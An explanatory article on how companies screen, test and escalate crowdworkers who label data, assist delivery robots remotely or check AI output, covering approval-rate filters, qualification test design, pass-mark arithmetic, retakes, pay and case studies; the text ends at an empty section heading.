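# Qualifying crowdworkers to supervise robots and check AI output: screening, skill tests and escalation

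## What it means to qualify a crowdworker

Crowdwork is paid work that a company divides into tasks and offers over the internet to a large pool of people. Much of it has gone into building artificial intelligence: people draw boxes around objects in photographs, transcribe recordings, or mark which of two chatbot answers is better. A company with thousands of workers cannot interview each of them or read everything they submit, so it needs a less laborious way to decide whom to trust with which tasks. Qualification is that whole process, from the first condition an applicant must meet to the checks that continue after months of work. The methods developed around simple labelling. Companies now also need to decide whom to trust with two harder jobs, helping robots remotely and judging what AI models produce, and it is far from clear how much of the old procedure works for them.

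### How a crowd platform works

A platform connects clients who have work to hand out with the workers who do it. The classic example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Its documentation called the client a "requester" and the unit of work a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Amazon gave the example of a client with 10,000 images to sort. Each image became a separate task, so hundreds of workers could work on the job at once, and the client could ask several people to sort the same image and compare their answers. Amazon said workers browsed a list that showed each task's reward and time limit before they accepted it. The reward was usually a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), and the client owed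 nothing until it had accepted the finished work.

Qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk was optional, and mostly left to the client. By default, any active worker could take any task. Clients who wanted a narrower group had to add conditions. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* explained how to do this with conditions such as a minimum number of approved tasks, a location, or a label the client had given to workers who did well on earlier jobs.

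Prolific, a marketplace that began with research studies, lets clients set the reward but requires at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. It calculates the hourly rate from the median time people actually took, because a client's estimate may be too short. When a client publishes a study, Prolific reserves the money for the full sample.

A managed annotation company takes a project description from a client, recruits, trains and supervises the workers, and delivers the labelled data. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) draws on several thousand questionnaires and a few hundred interviews to study how this work reaches people in France, Madagascar and Venezuela. Appen and Clickworker, which both started as self-service marketplaces, increasingly offer managed projects too. The study found that marketplaces mostly handled the preparation of training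 data, where volume and variety matter. Checking the output of finished AI systems went more often to firms with managers and longer contracts, and in Madagascar the researchers saw it only inside formal companies. The fieldwork ended in 2022, before the present demand for people to grade chatbots, so this pattern may have shifted. But the reason for it still applies, because checking needs closer control and often access to confidential material.

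The newest kind of platform is the marketplace for professionals. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) listed Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI labs improve their models. These professionals are paid by the hour, and they earn far more than the few cents paid for a HIT. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. The three kinds of business overlap. Prolific, for example, now has a group of "Domain Experts" alongside its ordinary participants, and Prolific's *Domain Experts* recommends paying them $30 to $100 an hour.

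### One worker, from application to escalation

A project at Centific, a managed annotation company, illustrates most of the sequence. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company had people mark personal information, such as passport and bank account numbers, in more than 40,000 texts from 13 countries and language regions. The aim was to teach language models to find and label such details.

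Before taking any test, a crowdworker must pass an *entry filter*, a condition that the company or platform can check from her record or papers, such as language, country, degree or past approval rate. Centific recruited worldwide and looked for specialists, many of them with a background in linguistics or language models. Prolific uses its own records to choose people for its group of "AI taskers", who evaluate AI output. According to Prolific's *AI taskers*, the company invites participants with high approval rates and strong past work to take a test, and nobody can sign up without an invitation.

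The next step is the *qualification test*, a set of tasks whose right answers the client already has. A tutorial often precedes it. super.AI's *Qualifying Workers* describes a typical process in which the worker reads explanations, looks at correct and incorrect examples, tries a few unscored items and then takes a scored test that the software draws from the client's known answers. The client chooses the pass mark and how long a failed candidate must wait before trying again. Centific required a score of at least 85% to enter production work. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a guide to the decisions that annotation teams face, presents screening workers on past tasks and testing them before they start as alternatives. Prolific combines the two by inviting workers based on their records and then admitting those who pass a test.

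A crowdworker who passes still does *supervised tasks*, which are real or realistic work that a more experienced person reviews. Centific ran its Polish project in three phases, beginning with a pilot of 80 to 85 texts in which expert reviewers looked at every flagged case, regardless of the level of agreement. In the training phase, with 1,000 to 1,200 texts, they reviewed 50% to 80% of the disagreements, depending on the region. In production, with more than 4,000 texts, they reviewed only 10% to 15% of the data, because reviewing is slow and expensive. Reviewing a smaller share as volume grows is sensible only if the earlier phases have caught the workers and instructions that would cause problems.

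To check later work, many platforms rely on *hidden checks*, which are tasks with known answers, called gold questions, mixed unmarked into the ordinary tasks. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes software that lets a client use one bank of these questions for the entry quiz and the later checks, with one accuracy threshold for both.

Depending on our Polish speaker's scores, Centific's quality team could then retrain her, remove her or give her more tasks. On a platform with *tiers*, meaning levels of workers with their own requirements and pay, good work can also lead to promotion, which tends to restart the qualification sequence. An ordinary Prolific participant whose record earns an invitation must still pass a two-part assessment before the better-paid AI studies appear on the dashboard. Mercor reduces this repetition a little by carrying a passed assessment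 over to comparable roles.

*Escalation*, the remaining step, applies to individual tasks, regardless of who did them. In Centific's production phase, at least two people labelled each text. If their agreement fell below 85%, an expert reviewer chose the better of the two versions, corrected it if necessary and made it the official answer. Even a good worker will have some texts escalated, because some texts are hard.

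Meena and colleagues all work for Centific, so this is the company's own account of its product. They report that labels became much more accurate from pilot to production. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the 85% test, because the company also rewrote its guidelines and training material and kept retraining people on their most common errors.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Every filter and test admits some workers who are not good enough for the task (*false acceptance*) and excludes some who are (*false rejection*). With a given test, a client can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

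Raising the pass mark on a screening test keeps out more applicants who can't do the work, but it also excludes more who can. If 100 people apply and 60 are capable, a moderate pass mark might admit 54 of the capable applicants and 8 of the other 40, so about one in eight of those admitted is not capable. A higher pass mark might admit 45 capable applicants and 2 of the others, which reduces the error rate to about one in 23. But the test then excludes 15 capable applicants instead of 6, and the same 100 applications yield 47 workers instead of 62.

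The client initially bears the cost of false acceptance, paying for bad labels and then for a reviewer to find them. Where two people label each item, one weak worker can also send a colleague's sound work to arbitration. If nobody catches the errors, they harm people outside the platform, who in Centific's case would be those whose passport numbers a model failed to recognise.

False rejection mainly hurts the worker, who loses the income and often never learns why. Mercor tells applicants that it has too many of them to give specific feedback. Prolific warns would-be experts that silence after an assessment may mean either a slow review or a score below the threshold. Sometimes the client is clearly at fault, as when a gold question has the wrong answer. Appen's software restores the worker's score once the client corrects or disables the question, but she can't continue until someone notices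 the error. Wrongful rejection matters more when a person depends on the platform for a living. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes turning to the site in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home, and relying on it as a full-time job.

On Mechanical Turk, clients could also reject finished work, which could lead to the worker being excluded from later tasks. Rejections counted against a worker's approval rate, and Amazon let clients use that rate as an entry filter, giving 95% as its example. In notes for a 2019 workshop on the Community Data Science Collective's wiki, the organiser described spending about eight minutes drawing boxes around palm fruits for $0.90. The client rejected the work because it had taken more than five minutes, and paid nothing.

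So the client sees the harm from lax standards but hardly sees the harm from strict ones, because it never sees the work the excluded people would have done. As long as applicants are plentiful and cheap to hire, it has a strong incentive to set strict standards and little incentive to ask how many good people it turns away. This presumably changes with lawyers at $400 an hour, because the client may struggle to replace a capable lawyer it wrongly excluded.

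### A stopped robot and a long answer

When a van blocks a delivery robot's way on a pavement, a remote operator watching the robot's video may have to get it moving again. If the operator steers it around the van, the job is *teleoperation*, direct control of the machine's movements from a distance. If the operator only confirms that the gap on the left is safe, and the robot plans and makes the movement itself, the job is *remote assistance*, in which a person gives advice or approval but the machine keeps control. Companies use the terms loosely, and one operator may do both jobs in a shift, but the skills differ. Teleoperation takes manual skill and a feel for delay on the video link, while remote assistance mostly requires reading a scene correctly. The same distinction applies to driverless cars, where mistakes can do more harm.

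A report republished by Alliance of CEOs described most sidewalk delivery firms of the time, including Coco and Kiwibot, as having remote operators who watched the robots and took over the driving when one stopped. R&D World contrasted Coco's reliance on people with Starship's aim of more than 99% autonomy, with remote assistance as a fallback. The trend is towards fewer interventions. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, reported that Coco's latest model operates fully autonomously. Some help, such as pressing the button at a crossing, doesn't require a qualified person. Serve Robotics, which has 2,000 robots in 20 cities, has a prototype that asks passers-by to do this, according to Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026).

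*Output checking* is the other kind of supervision. A model might write two pages on whether a tenant can break a lease early, and someone must then decide whether the answer is correct. No robot is moving, so the checker can take an hour. Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks* describes a test for roughly this job, in which candidates must find the factual errors in a text, highlight them and give references that prove they are errors.

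Supervising robots and checking AI output are both quite unlike image labelling, but in different ways. Robot supervision adds time pressure and a risk of physical harm. Centific could have two people work on each text and send their disagreements to an expert, but a robot stopped halfway over a crossing cannot wait for a second opinion. A client can throw away a weak labeller's work, whereas a weak operator may steer a sixty-kilo robot into someone. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reported that a vice-president of Coco blamed one collision on a combination of environmental conditions and "operator judgment".

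Rare failures make it harder to qualify workers for both jobs, especially through supervised tasks and hidden checks. In *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*, Lichtenberg (2025) relays a Serve co-founder's account of robots confused by sights that nobody had planned for. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 trips, a trainee who supervises 500 trips has about a 5% chance of seeing it. She could finish her probation with a perfect record that contains no evidence of how she would handle it. A checker who reads long answers that are nearly always right is in a similar position.

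The remaining difference is that people who check AI output may have to judge answers they could not have written. Amazon's example of a task was to name the colour of a car in a photo, and anyone who could judge that answer could also have given it. Someone checking two pages on tenancy law may be unable to write them. They may still be able to catch errors, because it is easier to spot a false citation than to find a correct one, and Prolific's test relies on something like this. But an answer can also be wrong because it leaves out the one exception that applies, and then there is no passage to highlight. The client has the same difficulty when it tests checkers, since it needs the right answers to score the test. For the hardest material, it may be hiring checkers because it does not know those answers.

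## Describing the work and deciding who may apply

A client can describe what a good worker would do even if it doesn't know the right answers. This task description lists what the worker must notice, decide and do, and which mistakes would do the most damage. It comes first because the entry filters and the qualification test depend on it.

### What the worker must notice, decide and do

Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked crowdworkers to rate pictures from AI image generators. Each worker saw a picture with a caption and judged how well the two matched and how real the picture looked. The instructions kept these judgements separate, so a picture of a man cycling with a friend on the back counted as an exact match for its caption even though some shapes and textures looked wrong. If the caption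 put a cat on top of a keyboard and the picture didn't, that counted as a minor discrepancy.

A client can base much of the test on a description like this. One obvious mistake is to rate a picture as a poor match for its caption because it looks fake, so the test needs a distorted picture that fits its caption and a realistic one that doesn't.

Ranking the possible mistakes by severity also helps a client design the test. For someone marking personal information, missing a passport number is worse than marking an order number. Suppose only two of a test's 20 texts contain a passport number. A candidate who marks nothing gets 18 right, or 90%, enough to clear a pass mark like Centific's 85%. A client that had listed missed passport numbers as the worst mistake would include more texts with passport numbers, or fail anyone who missed one. For an operator who confirms that a delivery robot's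 path is clear, the worst mistake might be approving a gap that a child is about to step into, which a still photograph can't test for.

Trial runs help find mistakes that nobody expected. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, had workers mark every mention of two particular people or things in a 244-word document, and refined the task over several rounds. The final software prompted workers to check their answers if they tried to submit within 75 seconds. If they had marked eight items in the first 19 words, it displayed a reminder to mark only the two that the client wanted.

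Precise questions can also improve the work without excluding anyone. Otani and colleagues asked workers who had passed the same filters to rate how well pictures matched their captions and how real they looked, using two versions of the questions. The first used typical labels for a five-point scale, while the second described each option more specifically and asked whether the picture looked AI-generated or real. With the second version, agreement between workers rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for caption match and from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers.

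### What the usual filters measure

Some filters follow from the task description. Someone comparing pictures with English captions must be able to read English, and a company can check that the lawyers it hires have a degree and that its remote assistants for cars have a driving licence. But the most common filters concern a worker's record on the platform, which may have little to do with the task. Most research on these filters comes from Mechanical Turk.

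The approval rate was the share of a worker's submitted tasks that clients had accepted. According to the closure notice in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), the platform automatically approved work if the client did nothing for 30 days. So a high rate could reflect lenient or absent clients as well as good work. *A panel for lemons?* (2019), which drew on 1,875 workers, examined how clients' bias towards positive ratings can make the rate less informative. Returned tasks did not affect the rate, according to the *FAQs*, so a worker could also protect it by sticking to easy tasks and returning hard ones unfinished.

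Still, the filter did remove some very bad work. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) compared workers recruited with different minimum approval rates on a task from the CoS-E dataset. About 17% of annotations were empty when the minimum was 80%, against 1.7% when it was 95%. But there were obviously bad annotations at every level. The filter seems better at excluding people who don't try than people who try and can't do the task.

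*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that recommended minimums rose from a 95% approval rate and 500 approved tasks in 2014 to 99% and about 2,500 in 2021. It also reports workers' complaints that 99% is unreasonably hard to reach, because clients often reject work without a logical reason, and that it penalises newcomers. The arithmetic supports these complaints, since someone with 5,000 submitted tasks can have 50 rejections and still be at 99%, while someone with 150 falls below it after two. If one client wrongly rejects a batch of ten, a worker with no other rejections needs 990 approvals to get back to 99%.

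The number of approved tasks measures persistence and familiarity with the platform. Workers could raise it by doing many quick tasks, and a forum guide that Kummerfeld quotes advised beginners to prioritize approval milestones over money for their first 1,000 tasks.

Clients often used location as a substitute for language. It is a poor substitute because, as Otani and colleagues note, many people in the United States mainly speak a language other than English, and workers elsewhere can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be there. Filters for income or occupation relied on workers' own answers to a questionnaire, which Amazon Mechanical Turk republished from time to time. A worker who noticed that nurses were getting better tasks could claim to be a nurse the next time the questionnaire appeared. Workers can misstate their education and first language just as easily if the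 client only asks.

"Master" status was designed to be harder to obtain. Workers could not apply for it; Amazon Mechanical Turk granted it automatically, using statistical models of approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work. But it depended heavily on clients' ratings, and *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020) objected that it had no clear criteria and was unrelated to the particular task. The evidence on its value is mixed. Trenge and Griffith's *Master Turkers* found that Masters gave less reliable answers on two established questionnaires, but Masters were the best group in the picture-rating study.

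### Four combinations of filters

To compare filters for workers, Otani and colleagues used 200 captioned pictures, half photographs and half generated by an early version of Stable Diffusion. They published the same job on the same day with four combinations of filters. Three workers rated each picture, at $0.04 a rating, and nobody was supposed to rate more than 40. All the workers were adults who had agreed to see potentially offensive content.

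| Other filters | Agreement on realism | Agreement on match | Median seconds per picture | Realism score: photographs minus generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 tasks, at least 99% approval | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.97 |
| The same, plus an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 1.60 |
| The same, plus country and a short test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.61 |
| Master status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 1.93 |

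The last column is a rough check that workers were not just agreeing on wrong answers, because a careful worker should see a larger difference between photographs and generated pictures.

Workers screened only by the record filter had thousands of approved tasks and almost perfect records, yet they agreed hardly more than random answers would. Adding the location filter helped most, despite VPNs. The test, which asked for the worker's first language and set two sample questions, improved agreement on captions but not on realism. This may be because it mainly removed people with weak English, though the experiment can't confirm this.

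Otani and colleagues report that extra filters, especially the test, shrank the pool of workers too much and made the job take longer. They don't say how many workers they lost, which a client would need to know to decide whether the test was worth it. The Master filter didn't slow the job down, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study.

I would not put much weight on small differences in the table.

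With up to 40 ratings per worker, 600 ratings could have come from as few as 15 people, so a few careless workers might have changed a group's result. Pay may also have mattered. At $0.04 a picture, the fastest group earned about $12 an hour and the slowest less than $6.

### The price of 5,000 approved tasks

An experience filter costs the client nothing, but a new worker has to do a lot of badly paid work to pass it. Kummerfeld called this work "qualification labour" and tried to estimate its amount.

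Kummerfeld first tried to establish how many approved tasks clients required, which papers rarely mention. Three recent papers gave a minimum of 1,000. Three posts on Amazon's blog mentioned 5,000 and a fourth mentioned 10,000. Forum users told beginners that most of the better-paying clients wanted at least 1,000, and often 5,000 or more. Kummerfeld concluded that minimums of 5,000 or higher were common.

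The estimate of the time needed to reach 5,000 tasks came from Reddit, where workers reported anything from a month to a year. The median across several threads was 2.25 months, which at an assumed 20 hours a week is almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds per task. The paper's abstract describes this as 2.25 months of full-time effort, but 200 hours is about five weeks of full-time work.

Even 200 hours is a rough figure. People who gave up had no total to report, and one thread came from someone who claimed to have reached 5,000 tasks in the first month and earned over $1,100. But the burden is plausible. Kummerfeld cites a median wage of $2.54 an hour on the platform and $4.14 for tasks with an experience filter, compared with a US federal minimum wage of $7.25. At the platform's median, a worker who took 200 hours to reach 5,000 tasks would earn over $900 less than at the minimum wage. The record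 was also tied to one platform, and Amazon's closure notice mentions no way to transfer it.

Kummerfeld then tested whether more experienced workers did better work, using 15 combinations of approval rate and number of approved tasks, with about 15 US workers in each. One task was marking mentions, as described above, and the other was rating how positive or negative ten short texts were. Workers with approval rates below 99% did consistently worse on both. On the first task, fewer than a quarter of them reached a score of 80, the standard for a good effort. Among workers at 99% or above, those with more experience did better on the first task, but on the second, workers in the middle of the experience range did worse than those at either end. With 15 people in a group, one person changes the result by almost seven percentage points, so this dip may be chance. Kummerfeld concludes that clients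 could set the minimum at 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality, and lower for some tasks.

Experienced workers may do better partly because they know which tasks to avoid. Of the people who opened the mentions task, 657 returned it, three times as many as finished it, and returns were more common in the groups that did well.

Surprisingly, requiring a 99% approval rate worked much better here than in the picture-rating study, possibly because Kummerfeld's workers were already filtered by location: all had to be in the United States. A test is still useful after this filtering. In a follow-up that required a 99% approval rate and at least 1,000 approved tasks, only 60 of 92 workers reached 80.

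### The case for cheap filters

A client can set a filter in seconds, without writing a test, finding known answers or paying anyone who fails. A filter may also be kinder to workers. *POQue* (2022), a study of how people understand everyday events, used one instead of a qualification test, which might have excluded capable workers who had merely misunderstood the task at first. It required a 98% approval rate, 1,000 approved tasks and a location in one of five English-speaking countries, then gave workers feedback and kept those who improved. This is reasonable treatment for the workers who get in, but the filter excludes a capable worker with 900 approved tasks before they can receive any feedback.

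Kummerfeld considered several alternatives. Screening questions at the start of a task cost little, but workers who fail them aren't paid for answering them. Dropping the weakest workers afterwards, or collecting more answers per item, moves the cost to the client. Lowering the minimum reduces the burden without removing it. Kummerfeld favours "controlled crowdsourcing", in which a client pays a broad group to do a short first task and invites only those who do well to the main job. The invited group may be unrepresentative, which matters for subjective questions.

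Dropping the approved-task filter may add little cost. Kummerfeld paid 60 cents for the mentions task. If a quarter of an unfiltered group did well, finding each good worker would cost $2.40, compared with about 92 cents at the follow-up's success rate. For a team of 50, the filter would save the client roughly $75 before platform fees. To pass it, each of the 50 would have needed 1,000 approved tasks, or nearly 40 hours of work at 140 seconds per task. One client isn't responsible for all that time, since the same record qualifies workers for many jobs, but $75 is still a weak reason to require it. A paid trial costs far more with professionals, so the case for checking their credentials first is stronger.

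### What studies report about screening

Published studies often leave out how they chose their workers. Of the 20 image-generation papers with human evaluations that Otani and colleagues reviewed, only two stated their filters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The team used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, after finding that it agreed with a human-checked sample about as well as human annotators agreed with each other.

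In 2018–2021, the papers reported screening for 186 tasks and using crowdworkers for 358, a ratio of about 52%. In 2022–2025, the figures were 341 and 476, or about 72%. These percentages may be slightly too high, because the screening count can include tasks that mixed crowdworkers with other people. They are also weak evidence of testing, since requiring an approval rate of at least 95% was enough to count as screening.

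The papers reported training much less often, for 18.7% of all tasks, and reported the annotators' language proficiency for 24.0%. Some researchers will have trained people without mentioning it. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation or evaluation, so other papers may report these details even less often. Studies that used people to evaluate AI output gave less detail about recruitment, training and quality control than studies that used them to build datasets.

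## Writing and scoring a qualification test

Entry filters select applicants who look promising on paper, and the qualification test checks whether they can do the task. The client has to choose the test items, agree on an answer key and set a pass mark. It must also decide how often applicants may take the test and whether to pay them for it.

### Choosing the items

The best source of test items is the work itself. The client takes a sample of real items and keeps them out of the paid job. *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of harmful teaching by AI tutors, did this.

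A random sample tends to contain too many easy items. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks, but the two groups hardly differed on easy ones. Suppose five of a test's ten items are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the pass mark is 8. A candidate then needs only three of the five harder items, and someone who gets 70% of hard items right will pass 84% of the time. A few easy items are still useful, because a candidate who misses them probably isn't reading.

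The mix of answers also matters, because it determines how well a candidate can score without checking each item. *CounterCount* (2026) needed people to count things in pictures, some of which showed oddities such as a parrot with four legs. Six of the ten trial pictures contained such oddities, so a candidate who answered from general knowledge without looking would get only four right. *SafeTutors* asked undergraduates to separate five sound questions in their subject from five with faults such as factual errors or ambiguous wording, so approving everything would score 5 out of 10. But a test with so many faults puts candidates on the alert, and the same people may stop looking for faults in real work, where perhaps one item in 50 is wrong.

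Ambiguous questions have no right answer to score, but a test can check whether candidates recognise them. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used such a test to select people to check reading-comprehension questions about long texts and report any with no single best answer. The test had a passage of about 3,000 words and ten multiple-choice questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. Candidates passed if they missed at most one of the clear questions, recognised at least one of the ambiguous ones, and accepted at least half of the clear ones as clear. The last requirement excluded people who called everything ambiguous.

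More often, ambiguous items drop out of a test without anyone deciding to exclude them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people matched quotes about vaccination to themes such as family or financial incentives. For the test questions, the researchers chose four examples on which earlier labellers had agreed very strongly. These are a fair check that people understand the labels, but they can't show how people would handle a quote that fits two themes, which is presumably the kind that causes trouble later.

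### Agreeing the answers

The client's staff usually write the answer key, and they make mistakes. *SemStyle* (2018), which had people rate picture captions, used only questions that the researchers considered clear, but workers still consistently missed a few. The researchers revised or removed these, and workers could also challenge an answer. Pang and colleagues found that a third question in their test was unintentionally ambiguous and left it out of the scores.

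A few wrong answers in the answer key can cause many good workers to fail. Suppose a test has 30 yes-or-no items and a pass mark of 25. A worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time if the key is correct, but only about 55% of the time if three of its answers are wrong. It makes sense to try the test on a few trusted people first and recheck every item that most of them miss.

Ratings on a scale need a different method. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had candidates rate 20 samples that experts had already rated, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of ratings. A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Candidates needed at least 0.65 on every quality they rated, and 167 of 787 reached that. This method doesn't penalize a candidate who rates everything one point too low. It is also imprecise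 with only 20 samples, since a measured correlation of 0.65 is then compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85.

For some work, a person has to mark the test. *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* (2026) needed Java programmers to pick out relevant lines of app code and rate descriptions of what the app did with personal data. The team recruited from Prolific's Domain Experts, whose expertise the platform has verified, but still reviewed ten samples from each person by hand. Only 16 of the 30 people who took this test passed, so the platform's verification could not replace it.

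### Length and pass mark

On a ten-item test with a pass mark of 8, a candidate who gets 90% of such items right in the long run passes 93% of the time. The chance of getting exactly eight right is 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 19%, where 45 is the number of ways to choose the two missed items. The chance of exactly nine is 39% and of all ten 35%. By the same calculation, a candidate who gets 70% of items right in the long run passes 38% of the time.

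If one applicant in five is the stronger kind, most of the people this test admits will be the weaker kind. Of 100 applicants, about 19 of the 20 stronger ones pass, but so do about 31 of the 80 weaker ones.

| Test | Stronger candidate passes | Weaker candidate passes | Stronger share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, pass mark 8 | 93% | 38% | 38% |
| 10 items, pass mark 9 | 74% | 15% | 55% |
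| 10 items, pass mark 10 | 35% | 3% | 76% |
| 30 items, pass mark 25 | 93% | 8% | 75% |

Requiring a perfect score on the short test produces as good a group as the long test does, but it rejects 65% of the stronger candidates instead of 7%. For this reason, *CounterCount* set its pass mark at seven out of eight (87.5%), estimating that requiring eight out of eight would have rejected about a fifth of excellent annotators. That estimate is right for people who are correct about 97% of the time, but the perfect-score rule would reject 57% of those who are correct 90% of the time.

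*RiskCueBench* (2026) required workers to label 50 videos and agree with experts on more than 98% of the categories. If each video had one such label, a single mistake was enough to fail, and someone who is right 99% of the time would fail about two times in five. The project ended up with seven annotators, and rejecting so many good workers is perhaps acceptable when a project needs so few.

Longer tests cost more. If each item takes a minute and the client pays $12 an hour, testing 100 applicants costs $200 with ten items and $600 with 30. The extra $400 keeps out about 25 weaker workers, or $16 for each. That is cheap if each of them would otherwise label thousands of items, but poor value if the whole job takes an afternoon. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer questions should be the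 square root of the number of labels a worker gives. By that rule, a worker who will give 100 labels should get ten questions, and one who will give 900 should get 30. The rule comes from research on numerical estimates, such as guessing prices, so it is only a rough guide for other tasks.

A good entry filter makes a short test more useful. If the stronger kind of applicant makes up half the pool instead of a fifth, they make up 71% of those who score at least 8 on the ten-item test and pass.

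These figures assume that the items are equally hard and that mistakes are independent. In practice, a candidate who has misunderstood one rule will miss every item that depends on it, so 30 items about three rules measure a candidate's accuracy less precisely than 30 varied ones.

Even a good test leaves a lot of doubt about any one person's accuracy. A score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%, and 25 out of 30 with anything from 65% to 94%. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) recommends calculating a range like this before dismissing a worker, because a client that fires many good workers gets a bad reputation and has trouble attracting more.

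### Retakes and pay

Allowing several retakes can cancel most of the benefit of a short test. If the weaker candidate can take the ten-item test three times, with new items each time, the chance of passing rises from 38% to 76%. The share of stronger candidates among those admitted falls to 25%, hardly better than admitting everyone. Reusing the same items is even worse, because people remember them.

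Allowing one retake of the 30-item test is easier to defend. It lowers the stronger candidate's chance of rejection from 7% to under 1%, but it also lowers the share of stronger candidates among those admitted from 75% to 63%. Whether a retake is worthwhile depends on how scarce capable people are.

Candidates who fail a test have still done the work, so paying them is partly a question of fairness. Pang and colleagues paid $5 for completing their test and another $5 for passing. With 148 candidates and 45 passes, that comes to $965 before platform fees, or about $21 for each worker admitted. The same team used Upwork, a freelancing site, to find people to write the questions. It paid all 37 finalists $30 each for a trial of about two hours and hired 22 of them.

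A client can also remove the unpaid or badly paid work that comes before a test. *Possible Stories* (2022) followed the advice in Kummerfeld's *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* and opened its qualification task to anyone on Mechanical Turk, with no minimum approval rate or number of approved tasks.

### From 200 candidates to 12

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) followed 200 Mechanical Turk workers through a test and a longer trial to find people who could evaluate computer-written summaries. All the workers were in the United States and had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

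Candidates studied definitions and examples, and then had to restate the instructions in their own words. The test had three documents, each with a summary to judge on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether all the information in the summary was in the document. The last document contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Candidates who failed this check received the grade "block". The others received "gold" for no mistakes, "silver" for one and "bronze" for more than one.

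Only 8 workers reached gold, 18 reached silver and 112 reached bronze. The other 62, nearly a third, fell into the block grade, which means they failed to follow a highlighted instruction despite almost perfect records. The standard for the rest was severe. If the 18 judgements were equally hard, someone who is right 90% of the time would miss silver more often than not, so the bronze group probably included some capable people.

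The 26 gold and silver workers could go on to an "endurance task" of ten assignments, about an hour's work. In each assignment, workers rated four summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they captured what was important. Nineteen people finished at least one assignment and 12 finished all ten. The team kept those 12, or 6% of the original group, regardless of the quality of their ratings.

On this task, the 12 workers agreed with each other more than the experts did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 compared with 0.20. The experts were three researchers who volunteered to do the same work, which is a small group for this comparison.

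The team then gave the 12 a new job, comparing summaries with a reference summary, and eight finished it within a week. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to make the unselected workers' answers usable without a test. Taking the median of groups of five raised agreement to 0.19. Dropping people who had worked too fast or done fewer than three assignments made almost no difference. MACE, a statistical program that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of everyone's answers, reached 0.38 by keeping 19% of the workers. A stricter setting reached 0.75 but left 12 of the 30 assignments without any answers.

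CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers find good workers, did nearly as well as the test, with an alpha of 0.51. The paper reports a cost per worker of $27 for the tested group, $31 for CloudResearch and $175 for MACE. But the $27 apparently leaves out recruitment, which had already cost $42.80 for each of the 12 workers. If so, CloudResearch was cheaper for a single job, and the client would need about 11 similar jobs to recover the cost of its own test.

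The paper states that all its experiments followed fair wage standards, but its cost table lists only $2 an hour for the qualification test. If the test had paid $7.50 an hour, as the endurance task did, the cost of finding each worker would have risen to about $107.

High agreement did not mean that the workers were right. The team compared 50 of the ratings with expert judgements and found a correlation of 0.03 for the tested workers, 0.10 for MACE and 0.08 for CloudResearch. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, reached 0.83. The workers' figures are so uncertain that their true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative, but some individual mistakes are clear. One candidate summary read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight", while the reference was about how rarely chief executives avoid the press. When asked how much of the candidate appeared in the reference, the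 tested workers and the CloudResearch workers each gave a median of 5 out of 5, while the experts gave 1. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that many workers make on the same item, which makes their agreement misleading.

### What a pass rate reveals

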